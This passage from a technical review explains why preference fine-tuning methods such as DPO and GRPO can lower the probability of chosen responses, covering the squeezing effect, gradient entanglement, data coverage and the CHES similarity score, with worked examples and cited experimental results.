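The constraint holds in expectation over fresh samples, meaning samples not used in training. A training set contains only a few of the responses the reference model could have written, and the policy can make both responses in a training pair more likely by making unsampled responses less likely. Selection weakens the constraint further. If a developer draws eight samples and keeps the best and the worst, the constraint still applies to the average change over all eight, but the two kept responses could both gain probability while the six discarded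 ones lose it. Sampling at a temperature below 1 also departs from the assumption.

The constraint does not bind off-policy pairs. If another source $\mu$ writes the responses, the expected change is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

This is positive whenever training brings the policy closer to that source by this measure. Chosen and rejected responses can then both gain probability on average, even on new samples. Theoretical work often assumes the on-policy case. For instance, *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) defines the training pairs as responses drawn from the reference model. Public datasets such as UltraFeedback rarely meet that definition.

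Rafailov and colleagues used their relation to explain why chosen responses lose probability after supervised fine-tuning. If developers fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, those responses should resemble samples from it. The average change in their log-probability is then the negative of a KL divergence, so their average log-probability must fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. An experiment with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the TL;DR summaries agreed with this explanation. When the model was fine-tuned first, the implicit rewards of both responses declined while the margin between them grew. Without fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the implicit reward of the chosen responses stayed above its starting level. In a robotic bin-picking task, the implicit rewards of a related method also fell after fine-tuning but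 rose without it.

The argument assumes that fine-tuning exactly reproduces the distribution of the chosen responses. Real fine-tuning only approximates it, so DPO can move the policy closer to that distribution and raise the probability of the chosen responses. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses still makes their probability more likely to fall, but the KL relation doesn't prove that it must fall in any particular run.

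### How often a response wins

The analysis so far takes each pair's label as given. But a response may appear in several pairs, and it may win some comparisons and lose others. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, related the change in a response's probability to two numbers. Its true chance of winning is the probability that a judge prefers it to its opponent, averaged over the opponents it meets in the data. Its implied chance of winning is the same average computed from the policy's implicit rewards with the Bradley–Terry model. Their theorem gives the change in the implicit reward after one gradient step as approximately

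$$\Delta\hat r_\theta(x,y)\approx 2\alpha\,\big(P_{\text{true}}-P_{\text{implied}}\big)\;p(x,y)\,\big\lVert\nabla_\theta\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $p(x,y)$ reflects how often the prompt and the response appear in the data. A response rises when its true chance of winning exceeds the implied one and falls when it is lower.

Chosen responses sometimes lose probability because DPO is correctly fitting the data as a whole. When training starts, every implicit reward is zero, so the implied chance that a response wins any comparison is one half. A response that wins 70% of its comparisons therefore gains probability at first. It stops gaining when its implied chance of winning reaches 70%, and if the policy overshoots to 80%, the next step lowers it. A response that wins only 40% of its comparisons loses probability from the start, even though it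 is the chosen response in 40% of its pairs.

Whether a response gains or loses probability depends partly on which responses it is compared with. The same response to a prompt may win 70% of its comparisons against a weak model's responses and 40% against a strong model's. If a developer replaces the weak model's responses with the strong model's, the response can start to lose probability instead of gaining it.

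However, the theorem cannot explain most displacement. In many datasets each response appears in only one pair, so a chosen response has won 100% of its comparisons. The implied chance is always below 100%, so the version of the theorem for finite datasets predicts that the chosen response's probability will rise at every step. Kim and colleagues saw this when they trained on a single pair. One step raised the probability of the chosen response, lowered that of the rejected one and left unrelated responses almost unchanged. But after one step on a whole batch of pairs, many chosen responses had lost probability.

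The formula includes the squared norm of the response's own gradient but omits its inner product with the gradient of any other response. In the earlier example with squared norms of 4 and 9, if the inner product were zero, the chosen response would rise by 4 and the rejected one would fall by 9. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the discrepancy to similarities in meaning between responses, which let an update for one response alter the probability of others. Even in the run with a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the chosen one gained probability, even though it was not in the data.

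The theorem also implies that every response outside the dataset keeps the same probability, which can't be exactly right because probabilities must sum to 1. If the chosen response goes from a probability of 0.02 to 0.03 and the rejected one from 0.01 to 0.005, the remaining responses together must lose 0.005. The result is best read as a description of the labels' direct effect on a response's probability, before the model's shared parameters spread that effect to other responses.

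### Causes that displacement does not require

Earlier work offered several explanations for why chosen responses lose probability. Tajwar and colleagues suggested that a model may lack the capacity to raise the probability of all chosen responses at once, and that having many training samples worsens the problem. Rafailov and colleagues pointed to the fine-tuning before DPO, and others to responses having several tokens. Razin and colleagues tested whether any of these factors is necessary by training on a single prompt with one-token responses, and the probability of the chosen token still dropped.

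The experiment trained on a single pair of one-token responses, so the loss of probability doesn't require many samples or responses of several tokens. Limited capacity isn't a necessary cause either, because a model with a billion or more parameters can easily fit one pair of tokens. The main runs did include fine-tuning on the chosen tokens, but Razin and colleagues found similar results for base models without this step, so prior fine-tuning isn't necessary.

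All of these factors can still contribute. Razin and colleagues accept the earlier observation that more samples increase displacement, and they show how this can happen. The clearest case is a dataset with contradictory pairs, in which the chosen response to one prompt is the rejected response to another. Additional pairs can also lower the probability of a chosen response when the responses in those pairs are quite different from it.

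The one-token runs seem to conflict with a result of Yuan and colleagues, who proved that the chosen response rises when both responses consist of one token. Their proof assumes that the policy spreads its probability evenly over a set of $M$ tokens, which includes both responses, and that training changes only the last layer of the network. The hidden embedding $h$, the vector the model computes from the text so far, stays fixed. Under these assumptions the inner product of the two gradients is

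$$\langle g_w,g_l\rangle=-\frac{1}{M}\lVert h\rVert^2,$$

which is negative, so each push helps the other. In the runs of Razin and colleagues, training could also change the hidden embedding. If the model stores similar vectors for the two tokens, moving the hidden embedding away from the rejected token also moves it away from the chosen one, and this can outweigh the gain in the last layer.

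## Where the lost probability goes

When the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, other outputs gain the lost probability. Ren and Sutherland argue that much of it goes to the outputs that were already the most likely, which they call the squeezing effect. The effect comes from the softmax function, so it occurs even in a simple classifier when training lowers one output's probability.

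### One push against one output

At a single token position, let the policy give output $i$ a score $z_i$ and a probability $p_i$. To push output $y$ down, training moves the scores in the direction that lowers $\log p_y$ fastest. A step of size $\eta$ changes them by

$$\Delta z_y=-\eta\,(1-p_y),\qquad \Delta z_i=\eta\,p_i\quad\text{for } i\neq y.$$

The target's score falls, and every other output's score rises in proportion to its probability. Softmax then multiplies each output's probability by $e^{\Delta z_i}$, where $\Delta z_i$ is the change in its score, and divides the result by the average of these factors, weighted by the old probabilities. An output gains probability only if its factor is above that average.

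The table shows two steps of size 1 on four outputs, both from the same starting point, the first against the least likely output and the second against the most likely.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After pushing D down | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| After pushing A down | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Pushing D down also makes B and C less likely, although the step was not directed at them. The factors for A, B, C and D are 1.82, 1.28, 1.11 and 0.39. Only A's factor is above the average of 1.54, so only A gains probability. Of its 0.108 gain, 0.037 comes from D and 0.071 from B and C. A second step of the same size would raise A's probability to 0.81.

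When the step pushes A down instead, B and C keep the same factors, but the average is now only 0.89, so all three other outputs gain probability.

### Guarantees and trends

Ren and Sutherland proved that a single step of this type always lowers the target's probability and always raises that of the most likely other output. Among the remaining outputs, those that were already likely tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. More outputs lose probability when the distribution is concentrated on a few outputs or when the target was unlikely to begin with.

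A small-step approximation shows where these trends come from. If $\eta$ is very small, an output other than the target gains probability exactly when

$$p_i>\sum_j p_j^2-p_y.$$

The threshold is higher when a few outputs hold most of the probability, because the sum of squares is then large, and when the target is unlikely, because less is subtracted from that sum. In the example, the sum is 0.435. If the target is D, the threshold is 0.385 and only A exceeds it. If the target is A, the threshold is −0.165 and every other output exceeds it. If all outputs start equally likely, the threshold is zero and the other outputs gain equal shares of the probability the target loses.

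Ren and Sutherland illustrated these cases with a classifier that had 50 possible outputs. When the distribution was nearly flat, the probability lost by the output they pushed down spread evenly over the others. In a distribution with several likely outputs, pushing down the most likely one moved its probability to the other likely ones and left the unlikely ones almost unchanged. Pushing down an output with a probability of about $10^{-5}$ in the same distribution made the most likely output rise sharply and all the others fall, including several that had been fairly likely.

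The analysis simplifies DPO by letting training change only the last layer of the network and by leaving out the push that raises the chosen response. When both pushes act on the same scores in the same context, their side effects cancel. In the example, raising B and lowering D together adds 1 to B's score, subtracts 1 from D's, and leaves the scores of A and C unchanged. The new probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.43, 0.49, 0.07 and 0.01, so B overtakes A.

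After the first token at which the two responses differ, their contexts differ too, so the cancellation is no longer exact. Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing dominates once the contexts are dissimilar, but leave a full analysis of the two pushes together to future work.

### Why the source of the rejected response matters

Ren and Sutherland compare training against an off-policy rejected response to pushing against an unlikely output, such as D, and training against an on-policy one to pushing against a likely output, such as A. This comparison must be made token by token, because any long response has a tiny probability as a whole. On-policy responses contain some unlikely tokens, since a policy samples a token with a probability of 0.05 one time in twenty. Off-policy responses also contain many likely tokens, such as those that complete a common phrase. The difference is that off-policy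 responses contain unlikely tokens more often, so training on them pushes against such tokens more often.

Averaging over many pushes makes the difference clearer. Suppose training pushes down tokens drawn at random from a source that produces output $i$ with probability $\mu_i$. The average change in that output's score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_i]=\eta\,(p_i-\mu_i).$$

If the source is the policy itself, the two probabilities are equal and the average change is zero for every output. If the source instead picks each of the four outputs a quarter of the time, a step of size 1 changes their scores by +0.35, 0, −0.15 and −0.20 on average. This makes the distribution sharper, even though the targets are chosen without regard to quality.

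A judge selected the rejected responses for being worse, so they are not random draws. With on-policy pairs, this selection leaves a net push against whatever the judge rejects more often than the policy's probabilities would predict. That push is the purpose of training. Off-policy pairs also add the sharpening. The formula explains why on-policy pushes should be milder, but it does not show that they are harmless, because it covers a single position and leaves out the links between contexts.

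### Tracking the probability in real models

To test whether squeezing happens in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They took 5,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and another 5,000 from Anthropic-HH, a collection of human-labelled dialogues. For 500 of the training prompts, they also tracked the probabilities of other responses, including ChatGPT's rewordings, answers to unrelated questions and random strings of words.

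In the main experiment, none of the tracked responses ended up more likely during off-policy DPO. The differences between them were consistent with DPO pushing the chosen response's probability up and the rejected response's down. The chosen response lost probability more slowly than its rewordings, while the rejected response lost it faster than its rewordings. Rewordings of the chosen response also lost probability more slowly than rewordings of the rejected one. With some other models, the chosen response's probability rose at first and fell later.

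Ren and Sutherland found that the missing probability went to the greedy tokens, which are the most probable tokens under the current policy. They added up the log probabilities of the greedy tokens at each position in the chosen response. This sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, or passes over the data, a larger gain than fine-tuning had produced in the log probability of the chosen responses.

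The sum measures how sharply the next-token distributions peak along the chosen text. It isn't the log-probability of a response the policy would write, because each greedy token is conditioned on the chosen response's earlier tokens rather than on earlier greedy tokens. The squeezing effect predicts that these peaks sharpen while the chosen response's probability falls. Ren and Sutherland suggest that sharper peaks also make models more likely to repeat phrases, because a sampler keeps picking the same likely tokens.

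They also tried zero, one and ten epochs of supervised fine-tuning before DPO. Probabilities fell faster during DPO after more fine-tuning. They attribute this to fine-tuning making the model's distribution more concentrated and the rejected responses less likely before DPO starts. The KL argument of Rafailov and colleagues also predicts that the probability of the chosen responses is more likely to fall after fine-tuning on them, so the result fits both explanations.

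The on-policy half of the account has less support. Ren and Sutherland did not repeat the tracking with on-policy DPO because its responses change with every round of sampling, which makes a fixed set of probe responses hard to interpret. Their direct evidence that likely targets cause less squeezing comes from the 50-output classifier and a change they made to the fine-tuning stage.

### Fine-tuning on both responses first

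If unlikely rejected responses cause squeezing, making them more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland therefore fine-tuned a model on both the chosen and the rejected responses, then ran DPO as usual. They argue that training on responses DPO will later discourage does little harm, because DPO pushes hard on pairs the policy does not yet separate and can quickly make the rejected responses less likely again.

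In a test on Qwen1.5-1.8B with 5,000 Anthropic-HH pairs, the probabilities changed as expected. Extra fine-tuning made the rejected responses much more likely, and the other tracked responses fell more slowly during DPO than in the ordinary procedure. The greedy sum dropped at the start of DPO because the push now acted on likely tokens, and it finished lower than in the ordinary procedure.

To see whether this improved the responses, they generated answers to 1,000 test questions with each model and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to choose between them. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the model trained on both responses.

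| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The model trained on rejected responses was slightly worse before DPO, as one would expect, and better afterwards. The size of the benefit is uncertain. With about 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is around 0.016, so the result after two epochs with Claude as the judge is indistinguishable from a tie. After four epochs, the new method was clearly ahead with both judges.

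Ren and Sutherland excluded degenerate responses from the comparison. They found these responses were less common with the new method, so the win rates may understate its advantage. But adding the rejected responses doubles the number of fine-tuning examples, and some of the gain could come from the extra training rather than from reduced squeezing. The experiment also used one small model and one dataset. Developers whose rejected responses contain dangerous instructions have a further reason for caution, because the first stage trains the model to produce those instructions.

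Another way to test the idea is to reduce the penalty on rejected responses that are already unlikely. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this for models that take both images and text. They multiplied the rejected response's term in the DPO loss by a weight that approaches zero when the policy already gives that response a low average log-probability per token. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, their full method scored 142.6 on a standard measure of caption quality, against 136.9 for ordinary DPO, and 74.6 against 71.1 on MMMU, a test of questions about images.

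Zhang and colleagues report that the weight accounts for most of the improvement. Their method also changes the fine-tuning stage and draws most of its rejected responses from the policy, so the main comparison combines several changes. The comparison also doesn't support fine-tuning on both responses. They say their first stage keeps rejected responses from becoming too unlikely, but the loss printed in the paper adds a penalty when those responses are too likely.

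### Probability on responses absent from the data

Squeezing moves probability to outputs that were already likely. The DPO loss also allows probability to move to responses that the reference model almost never produced, as long as they appear in no preference pair. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with three possible responses and one preference pair, where the first response is preferred to the second.

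| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The policy found by PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives the first response probability $a$ and the second probability $b$, the loss is

$$\log\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big),$$

which reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b=0$ and $a$ is positive. The third response does not enter the formula, so it can take up any share of the remaining probability. PPO cannot reach the policy in the middle row, because its objective includes the KL penalty, and that penalty is infinite for a response to which the reference model gives no probability.

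Xu and colleagues prove more generally that the policies PPO can reach using a reward model fitted to the data are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. If the reward model has errors that PPO can exploit, DPO can therefore end up with the same faulty policy, or with others that PPO would avoid.

The theorem describes which policies the loss allows but doesn't determine which one gradient descent finds. Suppose the policy stored a separate score for each response and the third response started with a tiny probability instead of zero. Training on the pair would raise the first score and lower the second by the same amount, and the first response would end up with nearly all the probability. Training could reach the policy in the middle row only with some other influence, such as shared parameters that raise the third response's score along with the first.

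A second experiment did use shared parameters. Xu and colleagues trained small neural networks on eight prompts and eight responses, with one best response for each prompt and preference data for only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of several responses that the data did not cover. One rose from 0.11 under the reference model to 0.23. The reward model trained on the same data also gave some of these responses high values, but PPO kept their probabilities low. The experiment shows that the problem can arise through ordinary training, but it does not measure how often this happens in a large language model.

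Xu and colleagues blame the narrow coverage of the preference data. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) also approaches preference fine-tuning through coverage. One common way to express the idea is to compare the policy $\pi$ with the source $\mu$ that produced the responses, using the largest ratio between them:

$$\max_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

A small ratio means that every response the policy is likely to write had a fair chance of appearing in the data. In the three-response example, the ratio for the policy in the middle row is infinite because the policy gives probability 0.9 to a response that the data could never contain. A fixed dataset may cover the policy well at the start of training but poorly by the end.

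Sampling from the policy helps with this problem. PPO generates responses as it trains, so once a response becomes likely, it soon appears in the samples, where the reward model scores it and the KL penalty applies. On-policy DPO can also correct such a shift by labeling new samples. If a response's probability has risen to 0.23, a batch of eight samples will include it about 88% of the time, and the judge can then reject it. With off-policy DPO, the probability of the same response could keep rising without the response ever entering the loss.

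### On-policy sampling does not remove the problem

Unlikely targets and poor coverage do not fully explain displacement. Research on group relative policy optimization (GRPO) shows that it remains a problem even when every response comes from the current policy. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method widely used to train models for mathematical reasoning. For each question, it samples a group of responses from the policy and gives each one a reward, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, is positive for correct responses and negative for incorrect ones. It determines how strongly the update pushes the probability of each token in the response up or down.

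GRPO works much like DPO, but with groups of responses instead of pairs. If six of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.58 and each incorrect one has an advantage of −1.73. Each incorrect response is therefore pushed down three times as strongly as each correct one is pushed up, and the total pushes up and down are equal.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how this affects correct responses. They used two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. For each mathematics question, they sampled eight responses and discarded the group if all were correct or all were incorrect. Otherwise, they made one GRPO update, recorded the average change in the correct responses' log-probability, and reset the model before the next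 question.

With the DeepSeek model, correct responses became less likely for a substantial share of the questions. With the Qwen models, correct responses to many questions became only slightly more likely. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement, a broader term than likelihood displacement because it also covers correct responses whose likelihood rises by less than some small threshold. Stale samples cannot explain the result, because every update used responses from the exact model that it changed.

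To isolate the cause, they repeated the updates with all negative advantages set to zero, so that only the correct responses affected training. For many questions, the gain became several times larger. The questions with the smallest gains under ordinary GRPO tended to have incorrect responses that were nearly right, or that reached the right answer in the wrong format. GRPO penalizes every token in such a response, including those in steps that a correct solution also needs.

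This is the gradient entanglement that Yuan and colleagues described for DPO, here among responses that all come from the policy. On-policy sampling does not prevent it and may even encourage it, since two samples from one model often share much of their wording. The measurements show that pushing down on-policy responses can limit or reverse a correct response's gain in probability. However, they cover only single updates on single questions, while a full training run averages many questions at each step, so they do not show how much probability correct responses lose by the end of training.

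*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that call tools, such as search engines, between steps. According to its theorem, incorrect responses do more harm when they have low probability under the policy and when their internal representations are similar to those of correct responses. The policy still writes all the text that training pushes up or down in probability, but it does so after reading tool output that it did not write.

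*ANCORA* (2026) offers another explanation, based on the small size of each group. Its idealised update spreads the push over all possible wrong answers, whereas GRPO concentrates it on the few that were sampled. The policy may then learn to avoid those particular answers instead of wrong answers in general. *ANCORA* also attributes the displacement found by Deng and colleagues to groups that contained only incorrect responses. This is a mistake, because Deng's team excluded such groups, and in GRPO they produce no push anyway, since every reward equals the average.

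### What the push against bad responses is good for

Deng and colleagues tested the simplest remedy for GRPO, which is to train only on correct responses. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way had an average performance 1.3% lower than with ordinary GRPO. For some questions, the correct responses also gained less probability than when the model was trained against incorrect ones as well. A larger rise in the probability of sampled correct responses therefore does not guarantee a better model.

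Deng and colleagues instead weaken the penalty on the tokens in incorrect responses that do most to lower the probability of correct responses. They report consistent gains over GRPO on mathematics benchmarks for models of up to 3 billion parameters. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds larger gains for most questions with positive-only training, but it too recommends judging negative responses token by token rather than discarding them.

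Near-misses are hard to handle because models also seem to learn the most from them. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) compared positive and negative examples on multiple-choice questions. During a critical phase of training, negative examples improved accuracy much more per example than supervised fine-tuning on correct answers did. Plausible wrong answers had more influence than other wrong answers, and training on correct answers alone did little to make them less likely. Discarding every response that resembles a correct one could therefore remove the most useful negative examples along with the most harmful ones.

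Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, question how far the squeezing effect explains a whole training run. They argue that a single downward push may favour the most likely outputs, but that later pushes and the upward push on chosen responses can change where the policy ends up. To separate these influences, they generated responses to held-out prompts with the fully trained model. At each earlier checkpoint, they then used inner products of gradients to calculate whether the upward and downward parts of the next update would each make those responses more or less likely. The calculations closely matched the actual effect of single updates.

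When a model was trained only with push-down, to make it forget unwanted text, the pushes moved it steadily towards its final responses. This is consistent with the idea that push-down alone has a predictable end point. In off-policy DPO on UltraFeedback, by contrast, the upward push accounted for most of the movement towards the final responses on held-out prompts from the same dataset, and the downward push had no clear effect in either direction. On prompts from another dataset, the downward push first moved the policy away from its final responses and later towards them, while the upward push did the reverse.

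These findings limit the squeezing account but do not refute it. Ren and Sutherland measured how sharply the policy's distributions peaked along the chosen responses, while Wang and colleagues measured progress towards the responses that the finished model wrote. Wang and colleagues also tuned their settings for stable training, whereas Ren and Sutherland ran DPO for up to eight epochs on 5,000 pairs, which gives the effects of repeated updates on already unlikely responses more time to accumulate.

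Wang and colleagues also removed the downward push from DPO early in training and, in a separate run, the upward push late in training. Each push was moving the policy away from its final responses at that stage, but removing it lowered the win rate. A push that opposes the policy's eventual direction can therefore still improve the policy, perhaps by stopping the other push from going too far.

With PPO and GRPO, the downward push opposed the final responses throughout training and roughly cancelled the upward push. Wang and colleagues interpret this as exploration, in which the downward push keeps the policy from concentrating too early on the responses that are currently most likely. Their measurements are consistent with this interpretation, but they acknowledge that moving away from the final responses does not by itself mean that the policy finds better ones.

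## What happens when the two responses are nearly identical

When the chosen and rejected responses are similar, training that lowers the probability of the rejected response tends to lower the probability of the chosen one too. Researchers disagree about which kind of similarity causes this, and about whether developers should avoid such pairs or look for them. The simplest experiments use single-word responses.

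### Training on one pair of words

Razin and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from Persona, a dataset that asks a model whether it would make a given statement, and used statements about whether the ends justify the means. They first fine-tuned each model for one epoch to answer "No", "Never", "Maybe" or "Perhaps" to statements that the ends do justify the means, and "Yes", "Sure" or a similar word to the rest. They then ran 100 DPO updates on a single prompt, with one chosen token and one rejected token. They did this with ten prompts for each pair of tokens and discarded any run in which the loss rose at some step, which left five to ten runs per pair.

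The table shows the largest drop in the chosen token's probability between any two points in a run, averaged over the runs. "Other spellings" are versions of a word in lowercase or with a leading space, which have their own tokens.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
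| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes"; another spelling of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah"; other spellings of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never"; other spellings of "sure" |

The largest drop in the chosen token's probability came when Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", but it was harmless. After 100 updates, the probability of "yes" had risen by 0.69 with a leading space and by 0.26 without one, so the model still gave the preferred answer. But when the chosen and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing, as "No" and "Never" do, words with the opposite meaning became more likely.

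These harmful gains could be brief. In the OLMo-1B runs with "No" over "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five updates. After 25 updates, it was no longer among the three tokens with the largest gains, and a lower-case "no" had gained 0.90. After 100 updates, two spellings of "no" shared most of the gain. A developer who stopped after five updates would therefore have had a model that often gave the wrong answer, even though more training would have led it to the right answer in a different spelling.

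The first probability in each row is a peak reached during training, not the starting value. With "Yes" over "No", Llama-3-8B had raised the probability of "Yes" by 0.53 on average after five updates, so the average starting value can't have been above 0.47. Some chosen tokens also recovered: "Sure" fell to 0.39 at its lowest, but after 100 updates it was 0.86 above its starting level. The formal definition of likelihood displacement compares the policy before and after training, so that run shows displacement only if one measures from the peak instead of the start. The loss kept falling after the peak.

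Without the fine-tuning stage, how far probabilities fell and which tokens gained varied by model. In Llama-3-8B, almost all the probability of "Sure" moved to "certain" and later moved back. In Gemma-2B, training on "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" in most runs during the first five updates. In OLMo-1B, the falls were smaller, about 0.15 at most, and words of opposite meaning had no notable gain.

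### Which tokens gain probability

Razin and colleagues explain these shifts by how a language model scores tokens. The model stores a vector $W_z$, called the token unembedding, for each token $z$. It computes another vector, the hidden embedding $h$, from the text so far. The token's score is the inner product of $W_z$ and $h$.

Consider first how DPO moves the hidden embedding. The direction that raises the chosen token's log-probability fastest is $W_w-\bar W$, where $W_w$ is the chosen token's unembedding and $\bar W$ is the average of all unembeddings, weighted by the probabilities of their tokens. For the rejected token the direction is $W_l-\bar W$. DPO adds the one and subtracts the other, so $\bar W$ cancels and the hidden embedding moves along $W_w-W_l$. The score of any token then changes in proportion to

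$$\langle W_z,\;W_w-W_l\rangle.$$

The tokens that gain the most likelihood are those whose unembeddings point in the same direction as the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, and the chosen token may not be among them.

A three-word vocabulary with two-dimensional unembeddings is enough to show this. In this example, the chosen token is "No", the rejected token is "Never", the hidden embedding starts at $(0,0)$, and the unembeddings stay fixed. The update direction is the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never", which is $(-1,1)-(-2,1)=(1,0)$.

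| | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token unembedding | (−1, 1) | (−2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Change in score | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Probability before the step | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Probability after the step | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.84 |

"No" is now $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely as "Never", so the margin has grown by 1 and the loss has fallen. But "Yes" now has most of the probability. The first coordinate can be read as the degree of agreement. "No" differs from "Never" only in being less negative, so the step shifts the model toward less negative words, and "Yes" is the least negative word available.

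If the rejected token is "Yes" instead, the update direction becomes $(-2,0)$. A step of half that length changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by +1, +2 and −1, and their probabilities become 0.26, 0.71 and 0.04. The chosen token, "No", again loses probability, but this time to "Never", which has a similar meaning. Two tokens with opposite meanings can therefore produce benign displacement, much as "Yes" over "No" did in the real models.

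Razin and colleagues tested part of this explanation in the models themselves by splitting $W_w-W_l$ into a component along the chosen token's unembedding and a component orthogonal to it. For Gemma-2B with "No" preferred over "Never", the lengths were 0.16 and 3.14, so the update direction was nearly orthogonal to the chosen token's unembedding. The orthogonal component was longer in all six cases in the results table, including the three with "Yes" preferred over "No", where the probability went to harmless spellings. The measurement supports the claim that probability can move to unrelated words, but it doesn't distinguish harmful pairs from harmless ones.

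### When the last layer protects the chosen token

Training also changes the unembeddings, and this always helps the chosen token. If $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens, the chosen token's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

$$\langle W_w-\bar W,\;W_w-W_l\rangle+(1-p_w+p_l)\,\lVert h\rVert^2.$$

The first term comes from the hidden embedding moving and can have either sign. The second comes from the unembeddings and is never negative. In the example with "No" over "Never", the first term is −1/3, and the second is zero because the hidden embedding starts at $(0,0)$. If the hidden embedding starts at $(0,1)$ instead, the three words are still equally likely, but the second term is 1, so "No" gains probability at first. Whether the chosen token's probability falls therefore depends on how much each part of the network contributes, as well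 as on how similar the two tokens are.

If training leaves the hidden embedding fixed, only the second term remains. Razin and colleagues use this to prove that, with a fixed embedding and a dataset of one pair of single tokens, the chosen token never loses probability. Yuan and colleagues prove a similar result, but they assume that several tokens start out equally likely.

Ren and Sutherland derived the squeezing effect with a fixed hidden embedding. Razin and colleagues conclude from the proof that squeezing alone can't explain the drops in likelihood in their one-token runs, and that any explanation must include changes to the hidden embedding. This argument applies only to single tokens, because the two pushes don't cancel exactly when the contexts differ.

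### A similarity score for whole responses

In a long response, the model computes a new hidden embedding before each token. Training the model to lower the probability of a token in the rejected response changes the unembeddings, which all contexts share. How much this change affects a token in the chosen response depends on the inner product of the hidden embeddings at the two positions. Most of the change carries over when the embeddings are similar, and none does when they are orthogonal.

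Razin and colleagues turned this into the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response:

$$H_w=\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|}h_{x,\,y_w,<k},\qquad H_l=\sum_{k=1}^{|y_l|}h_{x,\,y_l,<k}.$$

The subscript $<k$ means that the model has read the prompt and the response's first $k-1$ tokens. The score is

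$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

The inner product measures how strongly lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen response's. The squared norm measures how strongly increases in the probabilities of the chosen response's own tokens reinforce each other. A high score means the first effect is large relative to the second, which should make the chosen response's probability fall more.

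The formula has the same structure as the condition for gradient entanglement, but uses summed hidden embeddings instead of gradients. It takes much less compute because it needs only one pass of the model over the data, without computing gradients.

Some small examples show how the score behaves. Let $H_w=(3,1)$, which has a squared norm of 10.

- If $H_l=(1,3)$, the score is $6-10=-4$.
- If $H_l=(3,1)$, the two sums are equal and the score is 0.
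- If $H_l=(6,2)$, the rejected sum points the same way but is twice as long, and the score is $20-10=10$.

Two identical responses always score zero. A pair scores above zero when the rejected response's sum extends further in the direction of the chosen response's sum than the chosen sum does. The highest-scoring pairs are therefore not the most similar in the everyday sense.

The derivation makes several simplifying assumptions, mainly that training can change the hidden embedding of every possible text independently. In a real network, the same parameters produce all the embeddings, so changing one usually changes others. The theorem also gives only the rate of change at a single moment, when training on a single pair.

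In the theorem, each inner product has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions at the two positions. To get the score, Razin and colleagues replaced all of these coefficients with 1, on the grounds that most were positive. Across three models and two datasets, an average of over 69% were positive, so a fair number of the replacements have the wrong sign.

The score also leaves out the token unembeddings. For one-token responses, both sums consist of the same hidden embedding, which the model computes from the prompt. CHES is then zero for every such pair, so it can't distinguish "No" over "Never" from "Yes" over "No". It is informative only for longer responses, where the hidden embeddings can differ.

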